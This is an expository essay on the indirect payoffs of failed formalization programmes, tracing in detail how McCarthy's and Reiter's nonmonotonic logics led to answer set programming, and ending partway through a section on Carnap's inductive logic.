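# Indirect payoffs of formalizations that failed at their main aim

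## What counts as a failed aim and what counts as a payoff

Much of modern logic and computer science began with attempts to restate vague problems in exact terms. Several of the most ambitious attempts never solved their original problem, but other people found uses for the results. Research on common-sense reasoning in artificial intelligence (AI) is one of the clearer examples.

The computer scientist John McCarthy's 1980 paper *Circumscription* discusses an old puzzle in which three missionaries and three cannibals have to cross a river in a rowboat that seats two, and the missionaries die if the cannibals ever outnumber them on either bank. Anyone who hears the puzzle assumes that there is no bridge half a mile upstream, that the boat has its oars and that no sea monster will swallow it, although the puzzle mentions none of these things. McCarthy wanted computers to make such assumptions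 as readily as people do. He had proposed a program with common sense in 1960, and it still lacked this ability.

That line of research never produced a machine with common sense, but it led to answer set programming (ASP). In ASP, people solve search problems by writing logical rules whose stable models (roughly, the sets of conclusions that the rules both allow and fully support) are the solutions. People now use it to draw up work schedules and to find combinations of parts that make a valid product. *Towards Industrial-scale Product Configuration* (Baumeister, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a children's bicycle with four colours, four sizes for each wheel and optional wheel supports. The two wheels must match, the small sizes need supports, the large sizes can't have them, and yellow is available only with the two largest sizes. These rules allow 14 of the 128 conceivable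 bicycles, and the software finds a red one with supports and the smallest wheels.

Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński, who helped create answer-set programming (ASP), concede in *Origins of Answer-Set Programming* (2011) that the question of how to automate common-sense reasoning does not look particularly relevant to ASP as people now understand it. They also hold that research on that question was essential to ASP. The second claim is much harder to check than the first, because it is partly about what would have happened without that research.

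Other programmes have a similar history. In the 1920s the mathematician David Hilbert hoped to prove by elementary means that mathematics contains no contradictions. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap tried to define by logic alone how strongly evidence supports a hypothesis. Engineers on the Cyc project, which began in 1984, set out to write down everyday knowledge in a form computers could reason with. More recently, a small group of researchers has worked on agent foundations, the mathematical study of ideal reasoning and agency, in the hope of making advanced AI safe.

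### The terms

Formalization is the replacement of a vague notion or problem by exact definitions, axioms or algorithms. McCarthy's vague notion was jumping to a conclusion. His exact substitute, which he named circumscription, was a rule for concluding that the only things with a property P are those that the known facts force to have it. If F(P) is a sentence that states the facts about P, the rule adds every instance of

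F(Q) ∧ ∀x (Q(x) → P(x)) → ∀x (P(x) → Q(x))

where Q is any condition one might put in place of P. In words: if Q fits the facts as well as P does, and every Q is a P, then every P is also a Q. So P covers no more than it has to. Suppose the facts are that a, b and c are blocks. Circumscription then gives the conclusion that there are no other blocks. Add the fact that d is a block, and the conclusion no longer follows. This cannot happen in ordinary logic, where a proof from some premises is still a proof when more premises arrive. A logic in which adding a premise can remove a conclusion is nonmonotonic.

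McCarthy's circumscription rule is exact and does what he designed it to do. A formalization can succeed in that sense while the research programme around it fails. A programme's main aim is the result its founders said at the time that it would deliver. Here that was a computer program with general common sense, and circumscription was one part of the effort to build it.

A by-product is a tool, theorem, concept, lesson or trained group of people that came out of a programme and proved useful for something other than its main aim. Ohid Yaqub makes a similar distinction in *Serendipity* (2016). He sorted 118 discoveries that people had called serendipitous by whether the researchers were looking for something definite and whether the find solved that problem or a different one. In 1897 Eduard Buchner was trying to extract proteins from bacteria for immunization when he found that yeast extract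 with no living cells in it could still ferment sugar, a by-product that opened up the study of enzymes. Charles Goodyear discovered vulcanized rubber when a mixture of rubber and sulphur accidentally touched a hot stove, but this doesn't count as a by-product because he had spent ten years looking for exactly that.

Counterfactual credit is the part of a by-product's value that would have been lost or delayed without the programme. Suppose a tool saves its users £1 million a year for twenty years, but somebody else would have invented it four years later anyway. The programme then gets credit for £4 million of the £20 million. If users could have got nine-tenths of the benefit from a rival tool during those four years, the credit falls to £400,000.

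Real cases never come with such figures. According to Frontier Economics' *Counterfactuals for Research and Innovation Evaluation* (2024), a review for the British funding body UK Research and Innovation, nobody can observe what would have happened without an intervention, so evaluators have to estimate it. Rival tools are one source of evidence. Baumeister and colleagues cite a comparison from 2020 in which clingo, a leading ASP solver, proved as capable as any other system for interactive product configuration. That is a good result for clingo, but it lowers the credit, since manufacturers could apparently have managed with something else. (It covers only one use of ASP, and a rival may do the job as well while being harder to write rules for.)

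Independent discovery also helps show whether an idea would have been found anyway. Newton and Leibniz each developed calculus, so the absence of either would not have delayed it for long. Matt Clancy concludes in *How common is independent discovery?* that independent discovery is relatively common for ideas that people know will be big and much less common for the rest. Famous by-products may therefore owe less to the programmes that produced them than their fame suggests. But often nobody foresaw a by-product's importance, in which case fewer people would have been trying to find it.

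Lag is the number of years between the start of a programme and the first clear use of its by-product. Marek and colleagues trace the launch of nonmonotonic reasoning as a field to three papers of 1980, and the earliest ASP application they list, on product configuration, dates from 1998. The lag is eighteen years, or thirty-eight if counted from McCarthy's proposal of 1960. Evaluations can miss payoffs that take this long. Martin and Tang (2007), in *The benefits from publicly funded research*, describe a survey in which the economist Edwin Mansfield asked research managers at American firms how far their new products and processes depended on academic work of the previous fifteen years. He concluded that about a tenth of the innovations would have been impossible or significantly delayed without that work. The survey was a sensible attempt to measure counterfactual credit directly, but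 a fifteen-year window applied in 1998 would have excluded the papers of 1980.

### Four kinds of by-product

By-products differ a good deal in how easily anyone can trace them, so it helps to keep four kinds apart:

- a working tool, such as the ASP solver that configures the bicycle;
- a theorem or concept, such as the Turing machine, which Alan Turing devised in 1936 to settle a question that Hilbert and his school had posed;
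- a lesson drawn from the failure, as when researchers in nonmonotonic logic saw that toy puzzles could not show how fast their methods would run, and went looking for harder test problems;
- trained people who move elsewhere, such as the two master's students at the University of Kentucky who wrote what was probably the first working program for computing stable models, and then left with their degrees.

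Tools and theorems can be traced through software and citations. The people a programme trains are harder to trace, but they may matter more. Martin and Tang list seven channels through which research benefits an economy, and report that many studies rank the supply of skilled graduates as the most important one for firms. They also cite evidence that scientists who move into industry mainly bring ways of attacking complex problems, and make less use of the latest theory. If the useful part of the training is a general skill, a bright student could have learned it in another demanding field, so the failed programme deserves credit only for what the student gained beyond what that field would have taught.

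Lessons from failure need a stricter test than other kinds of by-product. Standard lists of research benefits have no separate category for them. Neither Martin and Tang's seven channels nor the more recent table in *NSF Economic Impacts* (Schnell, Litovitz and colleagues, 2026) has one, though the table ranges from publications, patents and degrees to new methods, products and firms. This may be partly because a lesson is so easy to supply afterwards, since any failure teaches that one approach did not work. A lesson should count as a by-product only if an identifiable person did something differently because of it, as the researchers who sought harder test problems did.

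### Failure against the founders' own words

People who stay in a field tend to redescribe its goals around whatever worked. By 1999, when Marek, Niemelä and Truszczyński set out ASP as a method for solving search problems, the research behind it looked like a success at that task, which nobody had promised in 1980. If the later description is the standard, few programmes in any field will count as failures. Yaqub finds the same problem in classifying serendipity. Goodyear seems to have had a lucky accident with a stove if we look at a single afternoon, but over ten years he found what he was looking for. The classification depends on the original motive and the period examined.

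The opposite mistake is to inflate the promise so that the failure looks worse. McCarthy argued that nonmonotonic reasoning is necessary for intelligent behaviour, not that it is sufficient, and he offered circumscription as "one candidate" for the job. Raymond Reiter's *A Logic for Default Reasoning* (1979), a report that preceded one of the three papers of 1980, proposed a logic for making default assumptions about a world that is only partly described, and gave a complete proof theory for a large class of common defaults. Those claims were modest, and both men did what they claimed. The field as a whole had larger hopes. Marek and colleagues recall an expectation that the new logics would represent knowledge concisely and make reasoning fast, and they date the first open doubts to around 1989. They were participants writing some two decades later, so their recollection carries less weight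 than a document from the time would.

Sometimes the founders disagree about the aim. Rice and Manheim (2022), in *Arguments about Highly Reliable Agent Designs*, found that supporters of agent foundations had given several partly conflicting accounts of how the work would make AI safe. In such cases, each stated aim needs its own verdict.

"Failed" also covers three different situations. A programme is refuted when somebody proves, or shows by decisive evidence, that its aim as stated cannot be achieved. Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems of 1931 are usually read as refuting Hilbert's programme in this sense. A programme is abandoned when people stop working on it without such a demonstration, perhaps because the money ran out or something better turned up. It is unfinished when work continues and the aim remains unmet.

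Some cases fit more than one category. Pfizer was developing the drug that became Viagra as a treatment for angina, but changed course when trials showed that it did little for angina and caused erections. This was mainly abandonment, with a fair amount of refutation. Different parts of one programme can also end differently. Around 1990 several researchers proved that basic tasks in the main nonmonotonic logics are, in the worst case, at least as hard as the corresponding tasks in ordinary propositional logic, and sometimes harder. This refuted the hope that these logics would guarantee fast reasoning. But how they relate to the general theory of default inference was still an open question when Marek and colleagues wrote in 2011.

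These distinctions affect how payoffs are counted. The refutation of a programme may itself be its most valuable payoff. If a programme is unfinished, its supporters can easily count a theorem twice, as a useful result in its own right and as progress towards the goal.

### Four questions for each programme

The definitions lead to four questions that one can put to any programme of this sort:

1. What did the founders promise? The best evidence is what they published or told their funders at the start.
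2. What was missing at the end? The answer should say whether the aim was refuted, abandoned or unfinished, and which part of it.
3. What did the programme pass on, and by what route? A by-product can travel in a paper, in a piece of software or in somebody's head.
4. Would it have come anyway, and if so how much later?

The answer to the third question can depend heavily on the method. Martin and Tang recount a 1976 study in which Julius Comroe and Robert Dripps traced the research behind major advances in heart medicine and classed 62 per cent of the key articles as basic science. Jonathan Grant and colleagues re-examined the study in 2003 and judged its approach unreliable. Using citation records instead, they traced five clinical advances and put the basic share at between 2 and 21 per cent. A confident account of how one idea led to another therefore needs checking against whatever records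 exist. The fourth question is harder still, since it also requires a guess about what would have happened otherwise. Another problem is that researchers tend to choose famous successes for case studies.

The questions have a practical use in AI alignment, the problem of making AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend. Some alignment research is formal in much the same way as the older programmes. One defence of it, which Rice and Manheim call "incidental utility", is that the work benefits AI safety even if it does not lead directly to a safe system. They point out that this defence is easier to sustain than the bolder ones but gives little help to funders dividing money between research agendas, since it does not compare them. To compare them, a funder would need some idea of how large such benefits usually are and how much of them would have arrived anyway.

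## From nonmonotonic logic to answer set programming

In 1980 the journal *Artificial Intelligence* devoted a double issue to nonmonotonic reasoning. Three of its papers, by McCarthy, by Reiter, and by Drew McDermott and Jon Doyle, started the field. All four wanted a formal account of how a person or program can sensibly act on assumptions that may turn out to be false. In *Non-Monotonic Logic I*, an earlier report with the same title as their paper, McDermott and Doyle (1978) described their subject as the beliefs of processes that must make predictions from incomplete information and revise them as observations come in.

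McCarthy considered probability as an alternative. He objected that people who hear the river puzzle assume there is no bridge before they have even thought of one, so they have no list of possibilities to assign probabilities to. On his view, a reasoner needs a way to form the normal picture of a situation before it can assign probabilities.

### Reiter's default rule

The standard example is the rule that birds fly. Reiter's 1978 survey, *On Reasoning by Default*, showed why this rule is hard to express in ordinary logic. If we write that all birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly, the statements contradict each other as soon as there is a penguin. We could instead write that all birds fly except penguins, ostriches, fledglings and so on, which is consistent but nearly useless. A program given only the fact that Tweety is a bird can't conclude that she flies, because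 it would first have to prove that she is not a penguin, an ostrich or any other exception.

Reiter's solution was a new kind of inference rule, the default:

Bird(x) : Fly(x) / Fly(x)

The prerequisite comes before the colon, the justification between the colon and the slash, and the conclusion after the slash. The rule means that if x is a bird, and it is consistent to assume that x flies, then we conclude that x flies.

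The difficulty is in the word "consistent", because whether an assumption is consistent depends on the program's other beliefs, which depend on which defaults it has applied, possibly including this one. Reiter avoided this circularity by guessing the final set of beliefs and then checking the guess. The check starts from the known facts and applies ordinary logic, together with every default whose justification the guess does not contradict, until nothing new follows. If the result is exactly the guessed set, that set is an extension, meaning a set of beliefs that a reasoner could reasonably hold.

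Suppose we guess only that Tweety is a bird. Nothing in the guess contradicts her flying, so the default applies and adds that she flies. The result contains more than the guess, so the guess is not an extension. If we guess that she is a bird and flies, the result is the same as the guess, so this is an extension. If we then add the facts that Tweety is a penguin and that no penguin flies, the default no longer applies, and in the only extension she does not fly.

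Some sets of defaults have several extensions. Brewka, Niemelä and Truszczyński (2007), in *Nonmonotonic Reasoning*, give the example of Professor Jones. Professors normally teach, heads of department normally do not, and Jones is both. She teaches in one extension but not in the other. Other defaults have no extension, such as "if it is consistent to assume that A is false, conclude A".

Reiter had anticipated the first of these problems. In the 1978 survey he discussed a pair of rules, "infer B if A cannot be proved" and "infer A if B cannot be proved". Applying either rule blocks the other, so the conclusions depend on which is applied first. Reiter called theories like this "clearly unacceptable". The logic he set out a year later still allowed them, and two decades after that the same pair of rules was a basic building block of answer set programming.

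### The doubts of the late 1980s

By the first international conference on knowledge representation, in Toronto in May 1989, people in the field were complaining openly. Marek and colleagues recall four complaints.

One problem was how to handle rival extensions. A cautious reasoner could believe only what all the extensions have in common, but this is often very little, and in Jones's case it leaves open whether she teaches. A bolder reasoner could pick one extension and believe all of it, but the logics included no rule for picking one. Poole (1985), in *On the Comparison of Theories*, had proposed preferring the answer that rests on the more specific knowledge. This settles the case of Jones, since heads of department are a special kind of professor. It doesn't help with the field's other stock example, Richard Nixon, who was both a Quaker (and so presumably a pacifist) and a Republican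 (and so presumably not).

Another complaint was that none of the logics explained what a default is. Suppose birds normally fly and birds normally have feathers. It seems to follow that feathered birds normally fly. But a default in Reiter's logic is a rule for drawing conclusions, so it cannot itself follow from other defaults. People who wanted to reason about defaults, as well as with them, had to start over with different tools.

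Speed was another problem. A problem is in the class NP if a proposed solution is quick to check, even if it is hard to find, as in Sudoku. In the early 1990s Georg Gottlob and others proved that default reasoning is harder than this in the worst case, even without variables. Checking a proposed extension requires working out which formulas follow from which others, which is already hard. The Finnish computer scientist Ilkka Niemelä, who later helped to create ASP, identified two independent sources of the difficulty, ordinary logical deduction and the resolution of conflicts between defaults. Even if deduction were instant, resolving the conflicts would still be as hard as any problem in NP. With variables, as Brewka and colleagues explain, no algorithm can reliably confirm even the conclusions that do follow.

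The last complaint was that no practical AI system then being built needed nonmonotonic reasoning. The test cases for the logics were all small examples, such as Tweety and Nixon.

These are participants' recollections, but documents from the time support them. In 1987 McDermott published an attack on the idea that most reasoning is deduction and that logic is the right theory of thinking. Reichgelt (1987), reviewing it, listed McDermott among those who had held that position. Doyle (1987), in *Logic, Rationality, and Rational Psychology*, wrote that he largely agreed with McDermott's observations. So two of the four researchers behind the 1980 papers had given up on the broader plan two years before Toronto, although their criticism was not limited to the nonmonotonic logics.

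### Stable models

People working on logic programming had meanwhile run into the same problem. Programs in Prolog, the best-known logic programming language, consist of facts and rules. From the start, Prolog also had a "not", which treats "not p" as true when an attempt to prove p fails. McCarthy pointed out in *Who did what in non-monotonic reasoning* (1984) that an older AI language, Micro-Planner, had a similar device, and that neither device came with a definite account of what it meant.

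A program without "not" has an obvious meaning: start with the facts, apply the rules until nothing new appears, and treat everything else as false. Negation spoils this. Lifschitz, in *Thirteen Definitions of a Stable Model*, gives a small example in letters, which works just as well with birds. Tweety and Pingu are birds, Pingu is a penguin, and a bird flies if it is not a penguin:

flies(X) ← bird(X), not penguin(X)

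The arrow means "if". We expect to conclude that Tweety flies. But if we read the arrow as ordinary implication, the rule also holds when Tweety is a penguin and nobody flies. Nothing can be removed from either interpretation, so preferring the smallest set of truths does not choose between them. The penguin interpretation is wrong because no fact or rule gives any reason to think Tweety is a penguin.

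In 1988 Michael Gelfond and Vladimir Lifschitz published the definition that most people now use. It applies to programs whose variables have already been replaced by particular names, and it works as follows:

1. Guess a set M of statements.
2. Delete every rule that has "not A" among its conditions, for any A in M.
3. In the rules that are left, strike out the remaining "not" conditions.
4. Work out everything that follows from the result, which is called the reduct. If this is exactly M, then M is a stable model.

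Take the program "a if not b; b if not a", which is Reiter's unacceptable pair. There are four sets to try.

| Guess M | Reduct | What follows | Stable? |
|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | a; b | a and b | no |
| a | a | a | yes |
| b | b | b | yes |
| a and b | no rules | nothing | no |

The program has two stable models, one containing only a and the other only b. A program whose only rule is "a if not a" has none. If we guess that a is false, the rule makes it true, and if we guess that a is true, step 2 deletes the only rule that could support it.

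This is Reiter's guess-and-check without general theorem proving, which was one of Niemelä's two sources of difficulty. Step 4 only requires applying rules that contain no "not", which a computer can do in time proportional to the size of the program.

The definition of stable models came directly out of the nonmonotonic logics. In 1987 Gelfond proposed reading "not A" as "A is not believed", borrowing from autoepistemic logic, Robert Moore's mid-1980s theory of agents who reflect on their own beliefs. The same year Nicole Bidoit and Christine Froidevaux translated program rules into Reiter's defaults, in effect defining stable models a year early. The 1988 definition could be understood without knowing either logic. Lifschitz adds that others also invented it independently.

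### How test cases became the point

Gelfond visited Lexington, Kentucky, in 1988 and gave a talk on his interpretation of "not". Victor Marek and Mirosław Truszczyński, who were studying autoepistemic logic there, wanted to know how hard it is to tell whether a theory in that logic has an acceptable set of beliefs. They answered the question for a narrow class of theories, using logic programs as an intermediate step. According to Marek and colleagues, that step turned out to matter much more than the result.

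Marek and Truszczyński translated a problem about graphs, meaning points joined by arrows, into logic programs. The problem is to decide whether a graph has a kernel, which is a set of points such that no arrow runs between two members and every point outside the set has an arrow to a point inside it. This problem was already known to be NP-complete, so every problem in NP can be translated into it. One way to translate it into a logic program is to write one rule for each point, which puts the point in the set if none of the points it has arrows to is in the set. The stable models of the resulting program are exactly the kernels. For example, two points a and b with arrows to each other give the program "a if not b; b if not a", whose two stable models, {a} and {b}, are the two kernels.

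Finding stable models is therefore NP-complete as well. In principle, a program that finds them could also be used for timetables, routes, circuit layouts or any other problem in NP. Marek and Truszczyński say they did not fully see this at the time. Their result about autoepistemic logic covered few theories, and Gottlob soon replaced it with a general one.

They came away from Toronto believing that the field needed working software. The program their two master's students wrote could handle about 20 variables. In 1992 they tried again with the Default Reasoning System, or DeReS, funded by the US Army Research Office. They promised the Army three programs, one to compute extensions, one to test whether a statement belongs to all of them, and one to test whether it belongs to at least one. They had no application in mind, but assumed that AI researchers would want default reasoning once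 it was available.

The Kentucky group needed problems to test DeReS on, and standard examples such as Tweety were too easy. Truszczyński had heard the computer scientist Donald Knuth argue in 1988 that random graphs are a poor test for graph algorithms, because graphs from real life rarely look like them. Knuth's alternative was the Stanford GraphBase, a free collection of graphs built from sources such as maps, dictionaries and novels. Each graph had its own identifier, so other people could repeat an experiment exactly, and the collection included families of similar graphs of increasing size. The group already knew that graph problems could be turned into default theories, so they wrote a second program, TheoryBase, which could generate an unlimited number of default theories from Knuth's graphs. They now say that the defining moment on the way to ASP was when they began to discuss testing.

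One of the TheoryBase problems was colouring. Take a triangle whose three corners must each be red, green or blue, with no two joined corners alike. In the notation of logic programs, the first group of rules gives every corner a colour:

red(1) ← not green(1), not blue(1)

There are nine such rules, one for each corner and colour. They work like the pair "a if not b; b if not a" stretched to three options, and they have 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 stable models, one for every way of colouring the corners. A second group removes the bad ones:

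F ← red(1), red(2), not F

If corners 1 and 2 are both red, this rule reduces to "F if not F", which has no stable model, so the rule eliminates every colouring in which both are red. The Kentucky group called such rules "killing defaults". There are nine of them too, one for each combination of side and colour. They remove the 3 colourings in which all the corners match and the 18 in which exactly two do, leaving the 6 proper colourings.

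As a theory of what to believe about the triangle, this works poorly, because it gives six rival belief sets and no reason to prefer any of them. Corner 1 is red in two of them, green in two and blue in two, so a cautious reasoner learns nothing about its colour. But anyone who wants to colour the triangle can use any of the six. The absence of belief sets is useful too. If we add a fourth corner joined to the other three, the program has no stable model, which is correct because that figure can't be coloured with three colours.

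Marek and Truszczyński noticed that the solution to each of their test problems was a whole extension, and that it hardly mattered whether a single statement belonged to all extensions or to one. Two of the three tasks they had promised the Army were therefore irrelevant. But they still thought of the graph problems as test material for DeReS, which was slow. It worked with the full default logic, so it had to keep proving formulas, and it searched through combinations of rules, and there are usually far more rules than statements.

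The solution came from Helsinki, where Niemelä had joined a group in 1985 that specified and checked distributed systems. The group had become interested in nonmonotonic logic as a way around the frame problem, the difficulty of writing down everything an action leaves unchanged. He built early reasoning tools and spent years working on ways to reduce the search. In October 1994 Marek and Truszczyński used part of the Army grant to bring more than 30 researchers to a workshop at Shakertown, Kentucky, to push for working systems and shared test problems. They showed prototypes of DeReS and TheoryBase. Niemelä went home with their graph problems, having decided to give up full default logic and work only on logic programs with stable models. He had no application in mind either. He wanted to see whether his search methods would still work on thousands of rules.

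His student Patrik Simons wrote the program, smodels, and the first version came out in 1995. It did much better than the best existing tools on colouring and similar problems. A version released the next year accepted rules with variables, so one short program could handle any graph supplied as data. Most of the field took notice only when Niemelä demonstrated it at a conference in 1997.

In 1999, Marek and Truszczyński and Niemelä proposed, in separate papers, stating search problems as logic programs and reading the solutions off the stable models. Lifschitz named this approach "answer set programming" the same year. Stable models were by then also called "answer sets".

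The change of purpose shows in how people read the rules. In *A Tarskian Semantics for Answer Set Programming*, Denecker, Lierler and colleagues use the example of a rule that every point of a graph must have a colour. On the original reading, the rule means that nothing is believed to be a point without also being believed to be coloured. Somebody colouring a map has no use for an agent with beliefs and just means that every point has a colour. Denecker and colleagues conclude that the original reading now obscures more than it explains, which would mean that the idea that produced stable models no longer helps people use them.

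### Solvers and their uses

ASP software normally works in two stages. A grounder replaces the variables with the names of actual things, and a solver then searches for stable models. The first stage can easily produce too many copies of a rule. *Answer Set Programming at a Glance* (Brewka, Eiter and Truszczyński 2011) gives the example of a rule with n + 1 variables, each of which can stand for either of two things. Simple substitution produces 2ⁿ⁺¹ copies of the rule, which is over two million if n is 20. All but two of these copies are redundant, and a good grounder never generates the redundant ones.

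Solvers improved quickly. The Kentucky students' program had handled 20 variables, and the first smodels handled a few thousand rules. By 1999, according to Niemelä, smodels compared well with the best programs for the satisfiability problem (SAT), the task of finding values that make a formula of ordinary propositional logic true. SAT solvers then improved sharply, and ASP solvers adopted their methods. In 2009 the ASP solver clasp entered the SAT researchers' competition and won at least one track. (Truszczyński co-wrote two accounts of this, one reporting a win in one track and the other reporting wins in two.) Clasp is also the search engine inside clingo, the current solver whose record on product configuration came up earlier.

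Answer set programming has had varied uses. Brewka, Eiter and Truszczyński describe a system to support the controllers of the American space shuttle. The crew normally followed plans written in advance, but parts could fail in too many combinations for anyone to prepare a plan for each. The system therefore worked out a course of action from a report of what had failed. Other programs put together teams of workers at the port of Gioia Tauro in Italy, reconstructed family trees of languages and species, repaired models of large biological networks and composed music. Work on product configuration in Helsinki led to a company, Variantum, and to a change in the language. The pair of rules that offers a choice between a and b was clumsy to write out for every component, so Niemelä's group added a single "choice rule" that does the same job.

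Most of this evidence comes from the people who built ASP, and their lists of applications don't always distinguish working systems from research prototypes. The lists show that ASP can do practical work, but not how much it does or how much money it saves. The most recent application covered here is the configuration software that Baumeister and colleagues described in 2025. It does the same kind of job as the 1998 application, so product configuration, at least, has lasted as a use of ASP.

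### How much of the credit is due

Answer set programming grew out of nonmonotonic logic, logic programming, databases and SAT. Each of the last three might have produced something similar without nonmonotonic logic.

Logic programming supplied the notation and the question of what "not" should mean in a program. Prolog needed an answer regardless of the papers of 1980, and people were working on one. In 1986 they had a theory for programs in which no definition refers back to itself through "not". That excluded some useful programs, such as the rule that a position in a game is winning if there is a move from it to a position that is not winning. Soon afterwards, the well-founded semantics covered all programs by allowing some statements to be neither true nor false. For the program "a if not b; b if not a", it leaves both a and b undefined.

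Both of these theories give each program a single intended meaning. Logic programmers wanted that, since Prolog answers a question by looking for a proof, and two rival meanings would be a nuisance. Database researchers wanted it too. When they added "not" to their rule language, Datalog, they considered it a defect that one query could have several possible answers. But ASP depends on a program having many models, one for each solution. Gelfond, Bidoit and Froidevaux accepted this in 1987. They came to it through autoepistemic logic and default logic, where rival belief sets had been a familiar problem for years, and I would give the programme most of its credit for leading them to it.

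Even this gives nonmonotonic logic somewhat too much credit. At least one other researcher reached the 1988 definition independently, and several of the thirteen definitions that Lifschitz collects do not use nonmonotonic logic. With so many ways to define it, the concept would probably have been found eventually, although new definitions are much easier to find once the concept is known. The near-simultaneous papers of 1999 are weaker evidence for this than they look, because the Kentucky and Helsinki groups had both worked on the logics of 1980 for over a decade and had exchanged test problems at Shakertown. We can infer little from their agreement about what would have happened without those logics.

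The strongest rival is SAT. Henry Kautz and Bart Selman had already shown that one can write a planning problem as a formula, give it to a SAT solver and read the plan off the solution, and that this can outperform programs made specially for planning. Brewka, Eiter and Truszczyński acknowledge that this is the key idea of ASP and predates it. SAT research also supplied most of the later gains in speed, while database research supplied much of the technique for grounding and the practice of separating general rules from data. Without nonmonotonic logic, people with hard search problems would still have had SAT solvers and constraint programming, an older approach that looks for values of variables within stated limits.

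They would have missed some convenience, and on some problems more than that. Suppose we define a town as reachable from the capital if a road leads to it from the capital or from another reachable town. Let two remote towns be joined to each other and to nothing else. If we translate the definition into ordinary logic in the simplest way, both towns can count as reachable, each because the other does. A stable model rules this out because every statement in it must be derived step by step from the facts. A SAT solver needs additions to the problem to do the same. One method adds a formula for each possible circle of this kind, and in the worst case the number of formulas grows exponentially. Another adds variables that record the order in which statements were derived. This avoids the exponential growth, but the problem is still larger and takes the solver longer. The advantage of stable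 models is therefore real but limited to some problems, including ones about roads, supply chains, electrical networks and family trees, which all involve definitions like this one.

Denecker and colleagues point to one more reason for caution. Marek and Truszczyński noted in 1999 that their method would work with any logic in which solutions can be read off models, and other people have since built good solvers on extensions of ordinary first-order logic. (Some of those extensions borrow their treatment of definitions from work on nonmonotonic reasoning, so they are not wholly separate.)

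The programme deserves a good deal of credit for the language of ASP and rather little for the power of its solvers. The practice of solving search problems by finding models was developing anyway. Nobody has measured how much better ASP is than the next best tool, or knows how long stable models would otherwise have taken to appear, but it would be hard to justify crediting the programme with anywhere near the whole value of ASP.

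Marek and colleagues also give some credit to the field's critics, whose complaints led researchers to turn to graph problems. Luck played a large part in this, since the Kentucky group would presumably have used common-sense test problems if a good stock of them had existed in 1992.

### What became of the original aim

Not everyone accepts that the aim was missed. Gelfond (2010), in *Personal Perspective on the Development of Logic Programming Based KR Languages*, argues that ASP can now express much of what the founders wanted to formalize, including defaults, their exceptions and the effects of actions. He handles the frame problem with just two rules, which together state that whatever is true or false now stays so at the next step unless there is reason to think otherwise. He says that twenty years earlier he did not expect to see such systems in his lifetime.

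In a small answer set program, a lamp is lit if the power is on and the lamp is not broken, and it is broken if lightning has struck and there is no lightning rod. If the program is given only the fact that the power is on, it derives that the lamp is lit. If we add that lightning has struck, it no longer derives this. If we then add that there is a lightning rod, it again derives that the lamp is lit. McCarthy described this behaviour in 1980, and here ordinary software produces it.

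Gelfond lists eight properties one might want in a language for representing knowledge and grades the original stable-model language of 1988 on each. It gets an A for mathematical elegance, a B for clear intuitions, a C− for expressiveness and an "incomplete" for usefulness on computational problems. It fails on the other four. Later versions improved the marks for expressiveness and usefulness but made no progress on the four failures, which Gelfond considers less important properties and sometimes not worth having. One of them is efficient reasoning, which the field had hoped for in the 1980s. Another, at issue in the feathered birds example, is that if two conclusions follow from what we know, adding one of them to our knowledge should not destroy the other. Anyone who thinks a theory of defaults must have this property will judge that this part of the aim is still unmet.

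The lamp example also shows where the work fell short of its larger aim. The program deals with lightning because a person thought of lightning and wrote the rule. It has no rules about a power cut next door or a child with a hammer. McCarthy's program was supposed to have enough general knowledge to cope with whatever came up, and a better logic does not supply that knowledge. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic-Based Artificial Intelligence* (2003, revised 2024), the study of knowledge representation has mostly absorbed McCarthy's plan to formalize common sense. In the terms used earlier, the hope of fast reasoning was refuted, the account of defaults is unfinished, and most researchers have abandoned the attempt to build a generally sensible program out of logical rules.

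Large language models, which learn from text and contain no hand-written defaults, are the programs that now come closest to McCarthy's hope. Some researchers pair them with ASP. The language model turns a problem stated in English into rules and facts, and the solver does the search. In 1980 McCarthy asked his readers to suppose that somebody had already translated the river puzzle into logic, so that he could focus on the reasoning. In these hybrid systems the language model does that translation and must also supply the unstated common sense. If it leaves out a rule, the solver will correctly solve a different problem from the one intended.

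## From Carnap's inductive logic to Bayesian epistemology

McCarthy objected that a reasoner needs a list of possibilities before it can assign probabilities to them. Rudolf Carnap had built systems that start with such a list. From 1942 until his death in 1970, he worked mostly on measuring evidence by logic alone, a project he called inductive logic.

Carnap distinguished two meanings of "probability". A doctor who states the probability that a smoker will develop lung cancer is reporting a frequency among smokers. A detective who thinks the footprints make the gardener's guilt probable is judging how far some evidence supports a hypothesis. Carnap's theory was about the second kind of probability, which he called degree of confirmation and wrote c(h, e), for hypothesis h and evidence e. In *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), he held that its value depends only on what h and e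 mean and is as independent of anyone's opinion as whether a conclusion follows from its premises.

In that book, Carnap planned to start with every function that obeys the axioms of probability, then proceed by "narrowing the class of c-functions and finally selecting one of them" (quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*). Carnap's student Richard Jeffrey later described the goal as a function for a language in which people could discuss both theoretical physics and tomorrow's dinner.

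### Possible worlds and their weights

Carnap's simplest languages contain names for things and words for their properties. Suppose there are three balls, a, b and c, and the only property word is "red". A state description specifies whether each ball is red. The eight possible state descriptions serve as possible worlds. We give each world a weight, with the weights adding up to 1. The probability of a sentence is the total weight of the worlds where it is true, and c(h, e) is the probability of "h and e" divided by the probability of e.

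If all eight worlds get the same weight, which is the obvious choice, nobody who uses these weights can learn from experience. Suppose that a and b turn out to be red. Two worlds remain, one where c is red and one where it isn't, each with weight 1/8. The probability that c is red is therefore 1/2, the same as at the start, and it would still be 1/2 after a million red balls.

Carnap therefore grouped the worlds by how many balls are red, ignoring which ones, and called each group a structure description. He gave every group the same weight and divided that weight equally among the worlds in it. The result is the measure m*. In the table, R means red and N means not red.

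| Red balls | Worlds | Equal weights | m* |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | RRR | 1/8 | 1/4 |
| 2 | RRN, RNR, NRR | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| 1 | RNN, NRN, NNR | 1/8 each | 1/12 each |
| 0 | NNN | 1/8 | 1/4 |

If a and b are red, the probability that c is red is now 1/4 divided by (1/4 + 1/12), which is 3/4. In general, after r red balls in n draws, the probability that the next is red is (r + 1)/(n + 2). This is the rule of succession, which the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace had derived long before in a different way. Learning is possible because m* gives more weight to uniform worlds. Only one world has all three balls red, so it gets the whole weight of its group.

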